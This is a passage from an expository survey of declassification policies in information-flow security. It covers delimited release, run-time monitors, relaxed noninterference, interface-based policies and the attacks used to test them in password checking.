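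Terauchi and Aiken addressed this problem by using types first. Where the types show that a piece of the program depends only on public data, the combined program runs it once and uses the result for both copies. Where a branch depends on a public condition, both copies go through it together. Only the parts that involve secrets still need the computationally demanding comparison.

### Checking while the program runs

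Neither method helps if part of the program doesn't exist until it runs. The JavaScript command `eval` runs a string as code, and that string may have just arrived over the network. When Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote in 2009, nearly a quarter of the pages with embedded JavaScript in Google's code search used `eval`. They built two monitors that follow a program as it runs and stop it before a forbidden step.

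The value-comparing monitor keeps a copy of the starting memory. At each `declassify(e)`, it evaluates `e` on the current memory and on the copy, and continues only if the results are equal. It therefore lets a program swap two secrets and then release their average. The monitor also keeps a stack of the levels of the conditions the program is currently inside, which serves the same purpose as pc. It stops any assignment to a low variable while a high level is on the stack.

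Generated code fits into the same scheme. Consider

`(if h then s := "l := 1" else s := "l := 0"); eval(s)`

where `s` is a high string. On reaching `eval(s)`, the monitor puts the level of `s` on the stack, and it then blocks the assignment to `l` inside the string.

But stopping the program can itself leak information. In `if h then l := 1 else skip`, the monitor stops the program when `h` is nonzero and lets it finish when `h` is 0, so an observer who sees it finish knows that `h` was 0. The wallet attack, started with a price of 8, leaks more. The hatch `h ≥ k` is false at the start for every three-bit balance, so the monitor stops the loop at the first true comparison. That happens on the first pass for balances from 4 to 7, on the second for 2 and 3, on the third for 1, and never for 0. Anyone who can see where `k` stops changing learns how many binary digits the balance has. Askarov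 and Sabelfeld accept such leaks in the value-comparing monitor. They argue that termination is a slow channel because, for secrets drawn uniformly at random, an attacker has a negligible chance of guessing the whole secret in running time polynomial in its length.

The other monitor, which tracks updates, closes this channel by being stricter. It maintains the set U during the run and stops at any `declassify` that contains an updated variable. Before the program enters a branch on a secret, the monitor inspects the code of both branches. It blocks entry if either contains a low assignment, a loop or an `eval`, and otherwise adds to U every variable that either branch could update. It doesn't allow loops with secret conditions. It stops the wallet attack at the first comparison, whatever the balance, because the loop has just set `k`.

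| Program | Delimited release | Type system | Value-comparing monitor | Update-tracking monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet purchase | satisfied | accepts | lets it finish | lets it finish |
| Wallet attack, starting price 8 | violated | rejects | stops it unless the balance is 0 | always stops it |
| `h := parity(h); l := declassify(h)` | satisfied | rejects | stops it unless `h` starts as 0 or 1 | always stops it |
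| Swap two secrets, release their average | satisfied | rejects | lets it finish | always stops it |
| `l := declassify(f(h)); l := h`, with `f` one-to-one | satisfied | rejects | stops it at `l := h` | stops it at `l := h` |

(The monitored language allows `declassify` only as the right-hand side of an assignment, so the wallet first has to store the answer to its comparison in a public variable.)

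Both monitors treat an input as a new secret. The value-comparing monitor writes the new value into its copy of the starting memory, and the update-tracking monitor removes the variable from U. This lets them handle programs that read secrets as they run, which the original definition handles badly. However, if an input occurs inside a branch on a secret, both monitors block all later declassifications, because the fact that the input occurred reveals information about that secret.

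Askarov and Sabelfeld implemented the monitors and ran them on a few short programs. Only the value-comparing monitor accepted the swapped average. Both monitors accepted the other main programs, a password checker, an auction bidder and a map page. The bidder reads the current bid and the user's latest maximum in every round, and releases only whether the maximum is higher. The map page releases the user's chosen location, receives drawing code from the map server in return and runs it with `eval`. The received code may not contain `declassify`, because the server could then write its own policy. A simple scan of the code's text can enforce this. These programs test what the monitors permit, but they don't show how much a monitor slows down a real web page, or how often it would stop one that people were using.

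### Timing, threads and newer verifiers

None of these checks covers running time. The type system and self-composition both accept a program that does a long calculation on secret variables if `h` is 1 and nothing otherwise, as long as the calculation finishes. The update-tracking monitor bans loops in such a branch but still allows one branch to be longer than the other.

Verdeca, a verifier for a subset of C with concurrent threads, covers leaks through running time. *Assume but Verify* (Murray, Tiwari, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) describes how it forbids branching on a secret or using one to choose a memory address, so that running time is independent of secrets even on a machine with caches. The restriction is blunt because it also excludes branches on secrets whose results no observer could tell apart.

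Verdeca keeps the policy separate from the code. In one example, a thread adds up secret numbers as they arrive, and another prints their average once there are at least six. The policy refers to the history of inputs and allows their average to become public once there are at least six. Immediately before the print, the programmer writes an `assume` stating that the variable `avg` is low. One part of verification shows that the program leaks nothing except through its `assume` statements. The other part, the audit, shows that the policy permits the release that each one marks. For the audit, the programmer must supply an invariant, here that the stored count and sum match the history. A thread that overwrote the sum with a multiple of one person's number would break the invariant, so the `assume` would fail the audit.

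Murray and colleagues used Verdeca to verify a sealed-bid auction server and a version of Wordle, among other programs. They say these are ten times the size of concurrent programs previously verified with declassification. The guarantee depends on unverified parts, including the input and output functions and the operating system's scheduler. Schoepe and colleagues had earlier shown how to encode a delimited-release policy in VERONICA, a logic for concurrent programs, so that a successful proof implies that the program meets the two-run definition.

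Proofs about checkers can be wrong. The approach of writing policies as `assume` statements goes back to a 2018 paper whose main proof had a significant flaw. The flaw and a correction were announced when the paper was presented. Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, repaired the proof with the help of an AI coding assistant and checked the result in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check found further errors in details of the 2018 correction. The theorem is that a condition on individual execution steps is enough for security, which makes it a possible basis for run-time monitors.

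Among the newest work, the logic *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking hatches directly. It expresses a what-dimension policy as conditional independence, which means that once the released value is fixed, every possible public output must be compatible with every remaining possible secret. Suppose `h` ranges from 0 to 7, and a program declassifies `h mod 4` and outputs `h mod 2`. If the declassified value is 1, then `h` is 1 or 5 and the output is 1 in both cases, so the output reveals nothing more about `h`. If the program instead output `h` itself, an output of 1 would be possible only when `h` is 1, and an output of 5 only when `h` is 5, so the proof would fail. The released expression always refers to the original input, which is stored at the start of a log that the program can extend but not alter, so laundering fails as it does under delimited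 release.

Unlike the formula for delimited release, Violet also handles programs that make random choices. If `v` is an unknown 0 or 1, then `l := (h + v) mod 2` passes, since either output is possible for any `h`. But the logic doesn't track how likely each output is, so the program would pass even if `v` were 0 in 99% of runs, and `l` would then almost always be the parity of `h`.

Using Violet requires someone to write proofs. A type system requires less work from the programmer. *A graded modal approach to relaxed semantic declassification* (Rajani, Coleman and Kanabar, 2025) puts the permitted function into the type of the secret, which can then be declassified only by applying that function. The design also permits a function that is harmless for reasons a type checker can't detect, such as the parity of `2*x`, which is always 0, if someone proves separately that it is harmless. *A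 Dependently Typed Library for Static Information-Flow Control in Idris* (2019) gets a similar effect without a new language. Trusted code builds an escape hatch as a function for one particular resource, and untrusted code may call it but can't make others.

Two other checkers from 2026 enforce different restrictions on releases. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) presents a type checker, verified in Rocq, that limits how attackers can influence declassification. The paper explains how delimited release could fit into its framework, but the checker doesn't compare outputs with a list of permitted expressions, and it ignores termination. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) presents a Rust extension that checks when data may flow. In its auction example, the highest bid stays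 secret until the program signals that bidding is over. The signal changes the level of the whole bid, so a programmer who wanted to reveal only whether the bid had passed a reserve price would still need an escape hatch.

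## How does relaxed noninterference turn permitted functions into labels?

Escape hatches are written into each program, so another program that handles the same secret may have hatches that release more. Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, attach the permission to the secret instead. The secret is labeled with a set of functions, and a program may make public only what it can compute from their results. The program needs no `declassify` command, because a type checker tracks the secret through the program and determines at each step what the policy still allows.

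### Functions as policies

Li and Zdancewic write their policies in lambda notation, which expresses a function without naming it. For example, `λx. x % 2` is the function that takes an input `x` and returns the remainder when `x` is divided by 2. The `%` means the same as `mod` in the earlier examples. To apply a function, one writes it in front of its input, so `(λx. x % 2) 7` is 1.

A function with two inputs takes them one at a time. `λx. λy. x = y` takes `x` and returns another function, which takes `y` and returns whether the two are equal. If `x` is secret and the policy makes the result public, that second function becomes public. Anyone may call it with a `y` of their own but can't inspect its contents.

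A downgrading policy is a function whose result is public when it is applied to the secret. A label is a non-empty set of downgrading policies, and it serves as the security level of a piece of data:

| Label on `x` | What may become public |
|---|---|
| {`λx. 0`} | nothing about `x` |
| {`λx. x % 2`} | whether `x` is odd or even |
| {`λx. λy. x = y`} | whether `x` equals a given public value |
| {`λx. x`} | `x` itself |

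The top row is the level high (H) because a function that always returns a constant reveals nothing about its input. Hicks, Swamy and Tsang (2007), in *Toward Specifying and Validating Cross-Domain Policies*, compare it to a password checker that rejects every password. The bottom row is the level low (L) because the identity function returns whatever it receives. All other levels lie between these two.

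Policies may use integers, constants, functions and operators. Library routines such as hashing count as operators. The policy language has no loops or recursion, so every policy terminates.

### What a label permits without listing it

If `x % 4` is public, then so is anything one can calculate from it. Li and Zdancewic therefore define the interpretation of a label *l*, written S(*l*), as the set of all functions that begin with a listed policy and then do something further with the result:

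S(*l*) = { n′ | n′ ≡ m ∘ n for some function m and some n in *l* }

Here m ∘ n means "apply n, then apply m", and ≡ means that the two sides are provably equal under a fixed set of rules.

For the label {`λx. x % 4`}, the interpretation includes `(x % 4) + 1` when m = `λz. z + 1`. When m = `λz. z % 2`, it includes `(x % 4) % 2`, which is the parity of `x` because `x` and `x % 4` differ by a multiple of 4. For example, 7 % 4 is 3, and both 7 and 3 are odd. An owner who permits `x % 4` therefore also permits `x % 2`. The converse fails because the parity of `x` does not determine `x % 4`.

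The published rules for ≡ cover substituting an input into a function and replacing equals by equals inside a larger expression, but they contain no arithmetic. On their own, they establish that `(x % 4) % 2` is permitted, but not that `x % 2` is equivalent to it. Li and Zdancewic use this case to show the benefit of a richer set of rules. Adding the fact that `x % 2` ≡ `(x % 4) % 2` would let a program release `x % 2` under the policy.

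Interpretations put the labels in order:

*l*₁ ⊑ *l*₂ if and only if S(*l*₂) ⊆ S(*l*₁)

A higher label permits less. With the arithmetic fact added, {`λx. x % 4`} lies below {`λx. x % 2`}. The checker may always treat data as if it had a higher label, because this only removes permissions. L is at the bottom of the order, and H is at the top because every label permits the constant functions, since m can be a function that ignores its input.

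Any two labels also have a join, the lowest label above both, and a meet, the highest label below both:

S(*l*₁ ⊔ *l*₂) = S(*l*₁) ∩ S(*l*₂)
S(*l*₁ ⊓ *l*₂) = S(*l*₁) ∪ S(*l*₂)

The join matters when a value could come from either of two sources. Suppose a public flag decides whether a result is `a`, with the label {`λx. x % 4`}, or `b`, with the label {`λx. x % 6`}. The result must respect both policies, so its label permits only the functions that both of them permit. Those are the functions of `x % 2`, because 2 is the largest number that divides both 4 and 6. The meet combines the permissions by taking the union of the two sets.

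The functions in a label can together reveal more than the label's interpretation includes. The interpretation of {`λx. x % 3`, `λx. x % 4`} does not include `λx. x % 12`, since neither remainder alone determines `x % 12`. But a program may publish both remainders, and an observer who sees 1 and 3 can work out that `x % 12` is 7. An owner therefore has to consider the functions in a label together, as with a list of escape hatches.

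### How a label changes as the program computes

The result of a computation on a secret needs its own label. Li and Zdancewic call the computation an action, and they say that an action *a* takes data from the label *l*₁ to the label *l*₂ if, for every function n₂ in S(*l*₂), the function "do *a*, then n₂" is in S(*l*₁). The new label can therefore allow a function on the result only if the old label already allowed *a* followed by that function on the original data.

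Their example starts with a secret `u` whose label contains the single policy

`λx. λy. λz. (x % y) = z`

One may divide `u` by a public number and ask whether the remainder equals another public number. The program computes `u % v`, where `v` is public. The action is `λx. λy. x % y`, and the result gets the label

{`λx. λz. x = z`}

We can check this by doing the action first and the new policy second, which gives "take the remainder of `x` on division by `y`, then compare it with `z`", exactly the policy on `u`. If `u` is 17 and `v` is 5, the program holds the number 2. It may publish whether that number equals 3, but not the number itself.

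Each permitted step strips one operation off the policy. A longer program shows the process from start to finish. The owner of `secret` allows its release only by hashing it, keeping the lowest 64 bits and comparing them with something public:

```
x := hash(secret);
y := x % 2^64;
if (y = input) then output := 1 else output := 0;
z := x % 3
```

| Data | Policy in its label |
|---|---|
| `secret` | `λs. λp. (hash(s) % 2^64) = p` |
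| `x` | `λs. λp. (s % 2^64) = p` |
| `y` | `λs. λp. s = p` |
| `y = input` | public |
| `z` | none but constants, so H |

The first three lines apply every step of the policy, so `output` may be public. The last line departs from the policy on `x` by taking the remainder on division by 3 instead of 2^64. No further calculation on `x % 3` can recover the comparison that the owner allowed, so `z` stays secret. The program is still acceptable as long as it does not make `z` public.

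It would be wrong to give `x` the same label as `secret`. That label would permit a program to hash `x` again and compare the result, but the policy for `secret` does not allow releasing the hash of its hash.

By default, the checker labels the result of an operation on two public values as public, and gives the result of an operation on a secret and a public value whatever label the downgrading relation allows. Any other operation on secrets gives H, and so does a branch on a condition that isn't public. Loop variables must be either L or H throughout, since a label that loses a step on every pass couldn't stay the same from one pass to the next.

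The same mechanism stops the laundering attack that released a number bit by bit through its parity. If `h` has the label {`λx. x % 2`} and the program computes `h div 2`, the values 2 and 3 both become 1. The result does not reveal the parity of `h`, so it gets the label H, and its own parity is secret too. The checker catches the attack at the division, before any attempted release.

Several labels may be correct for the same result, and H is always one of them. The lowest correct label is the most useful. To find it, the checker must split a policy into the step the program has just taken and a remainder, which is undecidable in general. Li and Zdancewic suggest searching only for remainders no longer than the policy itself, and they expect this to find most sensible answers. If the search stops too early, the only effect is that the checker keeps something secret that it could have released.

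### The theorem

Write σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the secret inputs of a program *e*. If the type checker accepts *e* as a program with a public integer result, then

*e* ≡ f (n₁ σ₁) (n₂ σ₂) … (nₖ σₖ)

where f contains no secret inputs and each n is a policy from the label of the secret it is applied to. The same secret may appear more than once. (The left-hand side is, strictly, *e* with its labels erased.) In words: the program equals a secret-free program applied to the permitted functions of the secrets. This is relaxed noninterference.

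For the hashing program, k is 1 and the pieces are

n = `λs. λp. (hash(s) % 2^64) = p`
f = `λg. if g input then 1 else 0`

The value of `n secret` is a function that compares its input with the 64 bits. The program f receives this function under the name `g` and calls it on `input`. Substituting everything back gives

`if (hash(secret) % 2^64) = input then 1 else 0`

which is what the original program puts in `output`. All that f ever has is the comparison, so it can't leak anything else about the secret.

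If every secret has the label H, then each n is a constant function, and the program equals one that contains no secrets. This special case is ordinary noninterference.

The proof first unfolds function calls until only integer operations, branches and loops remain, which changes the program's form but not its meaning under the rules. It then works through the typing of the unfolded program and collects the policies it uses. Some of the rules can discard a calculation that never finishes, so the equation guarantees equal results only when both sides terminate. Relaxed noninterference therefore misses leaks through termination, as delimited release does.

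### Why the rules are weaker than "behaves the same"

Li and Zdancewic's rules for ≡ distinguish some programs that always give the same result. For example, a loop that tries every value in an equality test behaves the same as the secret it finds, but the rules don't equate the two. If they did, permission to test the secret would become permission to publish it. Relaxed noninterference is therefore an intensional property, which depends on how a program computes its result as well as on what the result is.

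Sabelfeld and Sands work out that, under the extensional reading, each label divides the secret's possible values into the same indistinguishability classes as its functions would if they were used as escape hatches.

The intensional reading, however, makes relaxed noninterference violate semantic consistency, one of the principles that Sabelfeld and Sands recommend. This principle requires that a secure program stay secure when someone replaces a part that contains no declassification with one that behaves identically. Under the label {`λx. x % 4`} and the published rules, a program that releases `(x % 4) % 2` is secure and one that releases `x % 2` is not, although the two values are always equal.

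Sabelfeld and Sands also find no clear reason for choosing these particular rules. They report Peng Li's suggestion to accept only rules that preserve running time, so that an attacker could extract a secret no faster than by calling the policy functions. The published rules don't meet that standard. For example, they equate `(λx. x + x) e` with `e + e`, but a language that evaluates inputs before passing them on calculates `e` once in the first expression and twice in the second.

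### Policies over several secrets

The policies described so far let a secret be combined only with constants and public data before release. Li and Zdancewic call these policies local and give two cases that local policies can't express. In one, two numbers are secret but their sum is public. In the other, data may be released only in encrypted form. The policy `λx. λy. encrypt(x, y)` doesn't enforce this because it requires the key `y` to be public, which rules out the real key and lets an attacker supply a fake one.

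Global policies solve this by referring to other secrets. The label of σ₁ can be {`λx. x + σ₂`}, which permits adding σ₂ specifically. Releasing an average salary requires a policy of this kind over many secrets. The definition of S(*l*) must then forbid the further calculation m from mentioning any secrets, because m could otherwise bring in a third one and publish it.

Separate labels for each secret can contradict each other. If σ₁ permits the sum and σ₂ has the label H, the checker has to follow the stricter label and keep the sum secret. So the user writes a single list for the whole program, for example:

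- `σ₁ % 2`
- `λx. σ₂ = x`
- `(σ₁ + σ₂) % 8`

The checker derives each secret's label by replacing the secret's name with an input. For σ₁ this gives `λx. x % 2` and `λx. (x + σ₂) % 8`. For σ₂ it gives the equality test and `λx. (σ₁ + x) % 8`.

Suppose the program computes `a + b`, where `a` holds σ₁. The policy on `a` allows adding σ₂, but the checker must verify that `b` holds σ₂. If `b` held another secret or a number chosen by an attacker, the sum would reveal something the owner had not agreed to release. Confidentiality labels can't be used to verify this, because they describe where data may go, not where it came from.

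Li and Zdancewic therefore add integrity labels, which record how the program obtained a value. A value of type `int⟨σ₂⟩` must equal σ₂. If `b` has that type, the checker matches the addition against the policy, and the sum gets the label {`λx. x % 8`} from either operand. Taking the sum modulo 8 then gives a public result. With σ₁ = 13 and σ₂ = 6, the sum is 19 and the program may publish 3.

The theorem becomes simpler:

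*e* ≡ f m₁ m₂ … mₖ

where f again contains no secrets and every m comes from the global list. Since f receives all the results together, the whole list still needs reading as one. The example list has no entry for the parity of σ₂. But the published 3 is odd, and `σ₁ % 2` shows that σ₁ is odd too, so σ₂ must be even.

Some policies defeat the type system even though relaxed noninterference allows them. Li and Zdancewic give the policy

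`λx. λp. (x + p) * p`

and the program `(x + y) * y`, where `y` is public. The program does exactly what the policy describes. But the checker works on one operation at a time, and it must find a label for `x + y` before it looks at the multiplication. That label would have to say "multiply this by the same number that the program has just added". No label can say that, because the policy for an intermediate result has no way to refer to an earlier public input. The label {`λs. λq. s * q`} would be too generous, since it would let the program multiply by any `q`. So `x + y` gets the label H, and the checker rejects the program if its result has to be public. Accepting it would take an analysis that looks at the program as a whole.

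### The difference from delimited release

| | Delimited release | Relaxed noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | The programmer who writes the release | Whoever labels the secret inputs |
| Where it is attached | To `declassify` commands in the code | To the secrets, or to a global list |
| What the definition compares | Pairs of runs with equal hatch values | The program and a rewritten form of it |
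| How the checker finds a release | The code marks it | The checker infers it from the labels |

Li and Zdancewic describe their theorem as turning a safe program into the form of delimited release, where every release is explicit and matches a policy. Because the policies are written before the program, a recipient can use them as conditions for accepting untrusted code. The supplier provides a proof, built from the equivalence rules, that the code equals some f applied to permitted functions. The recipient needs to trust only the rules and a small proof checker, not the supplier's type system. Self-composition, which joins two copies of a program, does not produce a rewritten program that can serve as such a certificate.

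Relaxed noninterference puts permissions in labels rather than in the code that runs, so an unreachable `declassify` can't permit a release. For this reason, Sabelfeld and Sands judge that it satisfies the principle of non-occlusion, which delimited release violates.

Relaxed noninterference also treats encryption differently from delimited release. Under delimited release, a program that may publish a one-to-one encryption of `h` may also publish `h` itself. Under relaxed noninterference, a program with the label {`λx. encrypt(x)`} could publish `h` only if it were provable from the rules that some function m undoes the encryption. No such proof exists, because the published rules include nothing specific to `encrypt`. Adding a rule that decryption reverses encryption would make the proof possible if m could use the decryption operator without a secret key.

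Hicks and colleagues object that the labels are still part of programs, so an analyst can't read the policy separately from the code. The global list fixes much of this. They also object that a policy in either version always goes from secret to public, so it can't let one colleague see a result and keep it from another.

### Interfaces as policies

Comparing labels is the weak point in practice, because whether one label lies below another depends on whether functions are equivalent, and Li and Zdancewic had to settle for approximations. In *Type Abstraction for Relaxed Noninterference*, Cruz, Rezk and colleagues (2017) replace the functions with interfaces, which programmers already use in object-oriented languages. An interface lists methods, the operations that come with a value, along with their types. The policy on a secret is an interface that lists the methods whose results may become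 public.

Cruz and Tanter (2019), in *Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference*, explain the system with a secret string of type

`String ◁ StringLen`

The left side is the full type, for those allowed to see the secret. The right side is the public interface, which here contains only `length`. A program that calls `length` gets a public number. It may also call any other `String` method, but the result is fully secret. `String ◁ String` is a public string, and `String ◁ ⊤`, where ⊤ is the empty interface, is a fully secret one.

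Nested interfaces reproduce the step-by-step labels of the hashing example. The password's interface can list only `hash`, and the interface of the number that `hash` returns can list only `eq`, the equality test. A program can then publish the result of `password.hash().eq(guess)` but not the hash itself.

One label is below another when its interface is a subtype of the other's, which the compiler can decide by comparing their methods. This makes recursive policies possible. For example, a list's interface can let a program read the length of the first string and then treat the rest of the list in the same way. Li and Zdancewic had excluded recursion because it would have made the order on labels undecidable.

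The guarantee is also once again defined by comparing runs rather than by rewriting the program. Two strings are equivalent at `String ◁ StringLen` if they have the same length, so a function that takes such a string and returns a public answer must give the same answer for "cat" and "dog". One can check this for a single function without the rest of the program. The *ObSec* tutorial from PLEIAD, the Chilean laboratory where Cruz and Tanter worked, provides a web interpreter for trying the examples from the 2017 paper.

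That paper left open how to write code for secrets whose policies aren't known yet. A function that joins two lists of strings never looks at the strings, so it should work under any policy. Cruz and Tanter let a type contain a variable X in place of the public interface, with limits on what X can be. A search function that publishes whether a list contains a given word needs X to include at least `eq`. Limiting the most that X can reveal gives the function's writer more freedom. If a function has return type `String ◁ X` with no limit on X, the caller may choose X to be the whole of `String`, so the function can return only a string that was already public. If X may reveal at most the length, the function can also return a `String ◁ StringLen`.

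An interface can list only methods that the object has. Ordinary strings have no `encrypt` method, so the owner of a password can't permit the release of its encrypted form. Cruz and Tanter (2019), in *Existential Types for Relaxed Noninterference*, remove this limit with existential types, which work like a software module that names a type without revealing what it is and supplies functions that work on values of that type. These functions can come from anywhere, not just from the object's own methods.

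One example is an account store with three hidden types: a password, a proof of login and a salary. One function checks a password and, if it is correct, returns a proof of login. Another turns a proof of login into a salary. The last takes a salary and returns a public result showing whether it is above $100,000. Only the password check produces a proof of login, so the types prevent a program from testing a salary before the user has logged in. They don't protect against a careless module author, who could include a function that returns the password as an ordinary string.

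Both versions need a special type system to let programs compute with secrets. Ngo, Naumann and Rezk extended the idea in 2020. According to Rajani and colleagues, this extension uses a standard type system with no information-flow rules and derives its security proof from the abstraction theorem, a general result about programs that use hidden types.

Suppose a module hides a secret number behind a type X and supplies one function, `parity`, from X to ordinary integers. A program outside the module can do nothing with X-values except pass them around and call `parity` on them. The theorem applies to any relation between hidden values, provided that the module's functions give matching results for related values. "Has the same parity" is such a relation. It relates 2 and 4, so the whole outside program must give equal results for them, as `parity` does. Delimited release would impose the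 same requirement for the hatch `parity(h)`, and here an ordinary type checker enforces it.

In that system, according to Rajani and colleagues, policies determine what a program may release but not to whom. Their own 2025 language keeps security levels and permitted functions separate, so an owner could permit different functions for different audiences. A policy can also return a public value and a remaining secret with its own policy, which allows release in stages. If a policy has two steps, a program can stop after the first. In their example, a flag decides whether a secret goes through both steps and reaches its final level, or goes through only the first, which they require to be safe on all inputs. The language is a small core without recursion or mutable memory, both of which they leave to future work.

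## What does a permitted comparison protect in a password check?

A login program has to reveal whether the user typed the right password, so every attempt releases something about the secret. Sabelfeld and Myers allow this by declassifying a hash of the password, a scrambled value that the system stores in its place. Li and Zdancewic permit only a function that compares the password with a public value. Both definitions also accept some programs that publish the whole password.

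### Declassifying the hash

Sabelfeld and Myers model password checking as Unix systems do it. The system joins the password to a salt, a public string that it keeps for each user, and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It stores only the result, called the image. Three routines do the work (`||` joins two strings):

```
hash(pwd, salt) = declassify(buildHash(pwd || salt), low)

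match(img, salt, query) = (img = hash(query, salt))

update(img, salt, old, new) =
    if match(img, salt, old) then img := hash(new, salt) else skip
```

The only `declassify` is in `hash`. An honest user's `query` is secret because it is usually the password, and it becomes public only in hashed form. An attacker's `query` is a guess and is already public. The type system accepts all three routines for both kinds of user. It accepts `update`, which changes `img`, because `update` declassifies only expressions built from `old`, `new` and `salt`. Sabelfeld and Myers consider the routines secure because an attacker would still have to guess the password, and is unlikely to succeed if there are many possible passwords and the attacker knows little about the user.

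The stored image has to be public for this to work. If `img` were secret, the result of `match` would be secret too, and the program couldn't tell the user whether the login had succeeded. But a public image lets an attacker test guesses without using the login screen. Russo, Claessen and Hughes describe the usual attack in *A Library for Light-Weight Information-Flow Security in Haskell*, where someone who has the password file hashes a dictionary of common passwords and looks for matches. Linux systems with the Shadow Suite therefore keep this data in a file that only the administrator can read. With a salt, the attacker has to hash the dictionary again for each user, but an attack on one account takes no longer.

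### Attacks through the hash

Hashing hides a value only if there are too many possible values to try. Sabelfeld and Myers use this to adapt their wallet attack, which copies a secret `h` into `l` one binary digit at a time. They keep the loop but replace the comparison `declassify(h ≥ k)` with

`hash(sign(h − k + 1), 0) = hash(1, 0)`

where `sign` gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. For whole numbers, `h ≥ k` holds exactly when `h − k + 1` is positive. The program hashes one of only three values and checks whether the result is the hash of 1. Unless those hashes happen to coincide, this is the original comparison in disguise. Delimited release and the type system both reject the new loop for the same reasons as the old one.

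An older attack leaves the secret unchanged. Volpano (2000), in *Secure Introduction of One-way Functions*, compares `f(h)` with `f(h | mask)`, where `f` is a one-way function and `h | mask` is `h` with one chosen binary digit set to 1. If the two hashes are equal, that digit was almost certainly 1 already. For a secret of three digits, the attack needs three tests:

```
l := 0;
if declassify(f(h)) = declassify(f(h | 4)) then l := l + 4 else skip;
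if declassify(f(h)) = declassify(f(h | 2)) then l := l + 2 else skip;
if declassify(f(h)) = declassify(f(h | 1)) then l := l + 1 else skip
```

If `h` is 5, or 101 in binary, setting the first or last digit changes nothing, but setting the middle digit gives 7. The program therefore adds 4 and 1 to get 5. Written out in this way, the program passes Sabelfeld and Myers's type system because it never updates a variable that appears in a hatch. The type system would reject Volpano's own version, which is a loop that changes `mask`. Although every hatch is a hash, the attack recovers a 64-digit binary secret in 64 tests without reversing any hash.

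Volpano's remedy restricts what a program may hash for release. The hash `f(h)` is public only if `h` is a particular read-only variable. The hash of any other expression has the same security level as the expression, so `f(h | mask)` stays secret.

With that restriction, Volpano proves that leaking `h` is as hard as reversing `f`. For any program that passes the type checker, there is another that receives only `f(h)` instead of `h`. This second program may apply `f` to inputs of its choice and flip a coin once. It produces the same public results with at least the same probability, and takes at most one extra step. Any limit on the chance of finding `h` from `f(h)` in a given time therefore also applies to programs that pass the type checker, allowing for that extra step. The coin flip replaces the comparison with the honest user's input. That input is usually the correct password, so a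 malicious login program might otherwise exploit the comparison.

### A password with a unique hash

Delimited release itself provides no such guarantee. Sabelfeld and Sands give this program, where `noncolliding(pwd)` is true if no other password has the same hash as `pwd`:

`l := declassify(hash(pwd)); if noncolliding(pwd) then l := pwd`

The definition compares two memories in which the hatch `hash(pwd)` has the same value. If the passwords are equal, the outputs are equal. If the passwords differ, they still share a hash, so `noncolliding` is false for both and `l` keeps that hash. The outputs are equal in both cases, so the program satisfies delimited release even though it publishes every password whose hash no other password shares.

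There are about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ passwords of eight printable characters, and a 128-bit hash has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the hash behaves like a random function, the chance that any two of those passwords share a value is about one in 15 million. If none do, each hash identifies a single password, and delimited release accepts the direct assignment `l := pwd` as long as `declassify(hash(pwd))` appears somewhere in the program.

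The type system still blocks `l := pwd`, so the weakness is only in the definition. A hash protects a password only from observers with limited computing power, and the definition sets no such limit.

### Permitting only the comparison

In Li and Zdancewic's framework, the label on the password contains one policy:

`λx. λy. x = y`

A program may check whether the password equals a public value and publish the result. It can't publish the password's hash, so this policy doesn't enable an offline dictionary attack.

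However, the policy doesn't limit the number of questions. Applied to the password, it yields a public function `g` that answers whether its input is the password. Li and Zdancewic themselves give a program that calls `g` until it finds out:

`λg. (fix r(x) = if g(x) then x else r(x + 1)) 0`

Here `fix` defines a function `r` that can call itself. The program tries 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, and returns the first value for which `g` returns true. If the password is 3, it makes four calls and returns 3.

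The loop above satisfies relaxed noninterference because the theorem requires a program to equal some secret-free f applied to permitted functions of the secret, and the loop is such an f. It makes the whole password public through the one operation that the owner allowed. Li and Zdancewic accept this because a password of `k` binary digits has 2^k possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work of the search.

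### Is the comparison policy the same as full release?

The answers to "is it 0?", "is it 1?" and so on for every value determine the password completely. Two different passwords disagree on at least one of those answers, so a policy that permits all these comparisons puts every password in its own indistinguishability class. The policy `λx. x`, which releases the password itself, does the same. Sabelfeld and Sands conclude that the two policies are equivalent under an extensional reading, which considers only results.

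Li and Zdancewic's equivalence rules avoid this result because they don't equate the search loop with the password it finds. The rules can rewrite the body of a loop, but none of them evaluates the loop.

Sabelfeld and Sands agree that the distinction is worth making, since leaking a secret through equality tests is much slower than copying it. But they object that the published rules don't track speed. Suppose a program calls `g` once and then doubles the result 30 times. The rules allow each doubling `(λx. x + x) e` to be replaced with `e + e`, which duplicates the calculation of `e`. After 30 replacements, the program contains more than a billion calls to `g`, yet it is still equal to the original under the rules. The extra calls all repeat the same query, so this isn't an attack. But it means that even if the f in the theorem needs exponential time to find the password, the equation alone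 doesn't show that the original program does.

The objection is correct about the equation, but Li and Zdancewic defend the password policy with a separate argument. They borrow from Volpano and Smith the result that any program limited to such tests takes exponentially long on average to find the password.

The extensional reading also hides an important practical difference between policies. If the owner permits `λx. λy. x < y` instead of the equality test, the indistinguishability classes are the same, with one value in each. But an attacker can then find a four-digit PIN in at most 14 tests by halving the range each time, while equality tests can take 9,999.

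### Relative secrecy

Volpano and Smith (2000), in *Verifying secrets and relative secrecy*, justify allowing equality tests on a secret by how much work an attacker would need to learn it. Their example is a cash machine, which lets anyone with a lost or stolen card check whether a given string is its PIN. They add a test called `match` to the language and prove that no program accepted by their type system can leak the secret in time polynomial in its length.

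Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference*, proves a version of this by counting. A failed `match` rules out one candidate. If a program makes at most k² tests on a secret of `k` binary digits, then for `k` = 5 it can test at most 25 of the 32 possible secrets. If every answer is no, at least seven values remain untested. The program is deterministic and gets the same answers for any two of these values, so it produces the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. The argument works for any polynomial number of tests, because 2^k eventually outgrows it.

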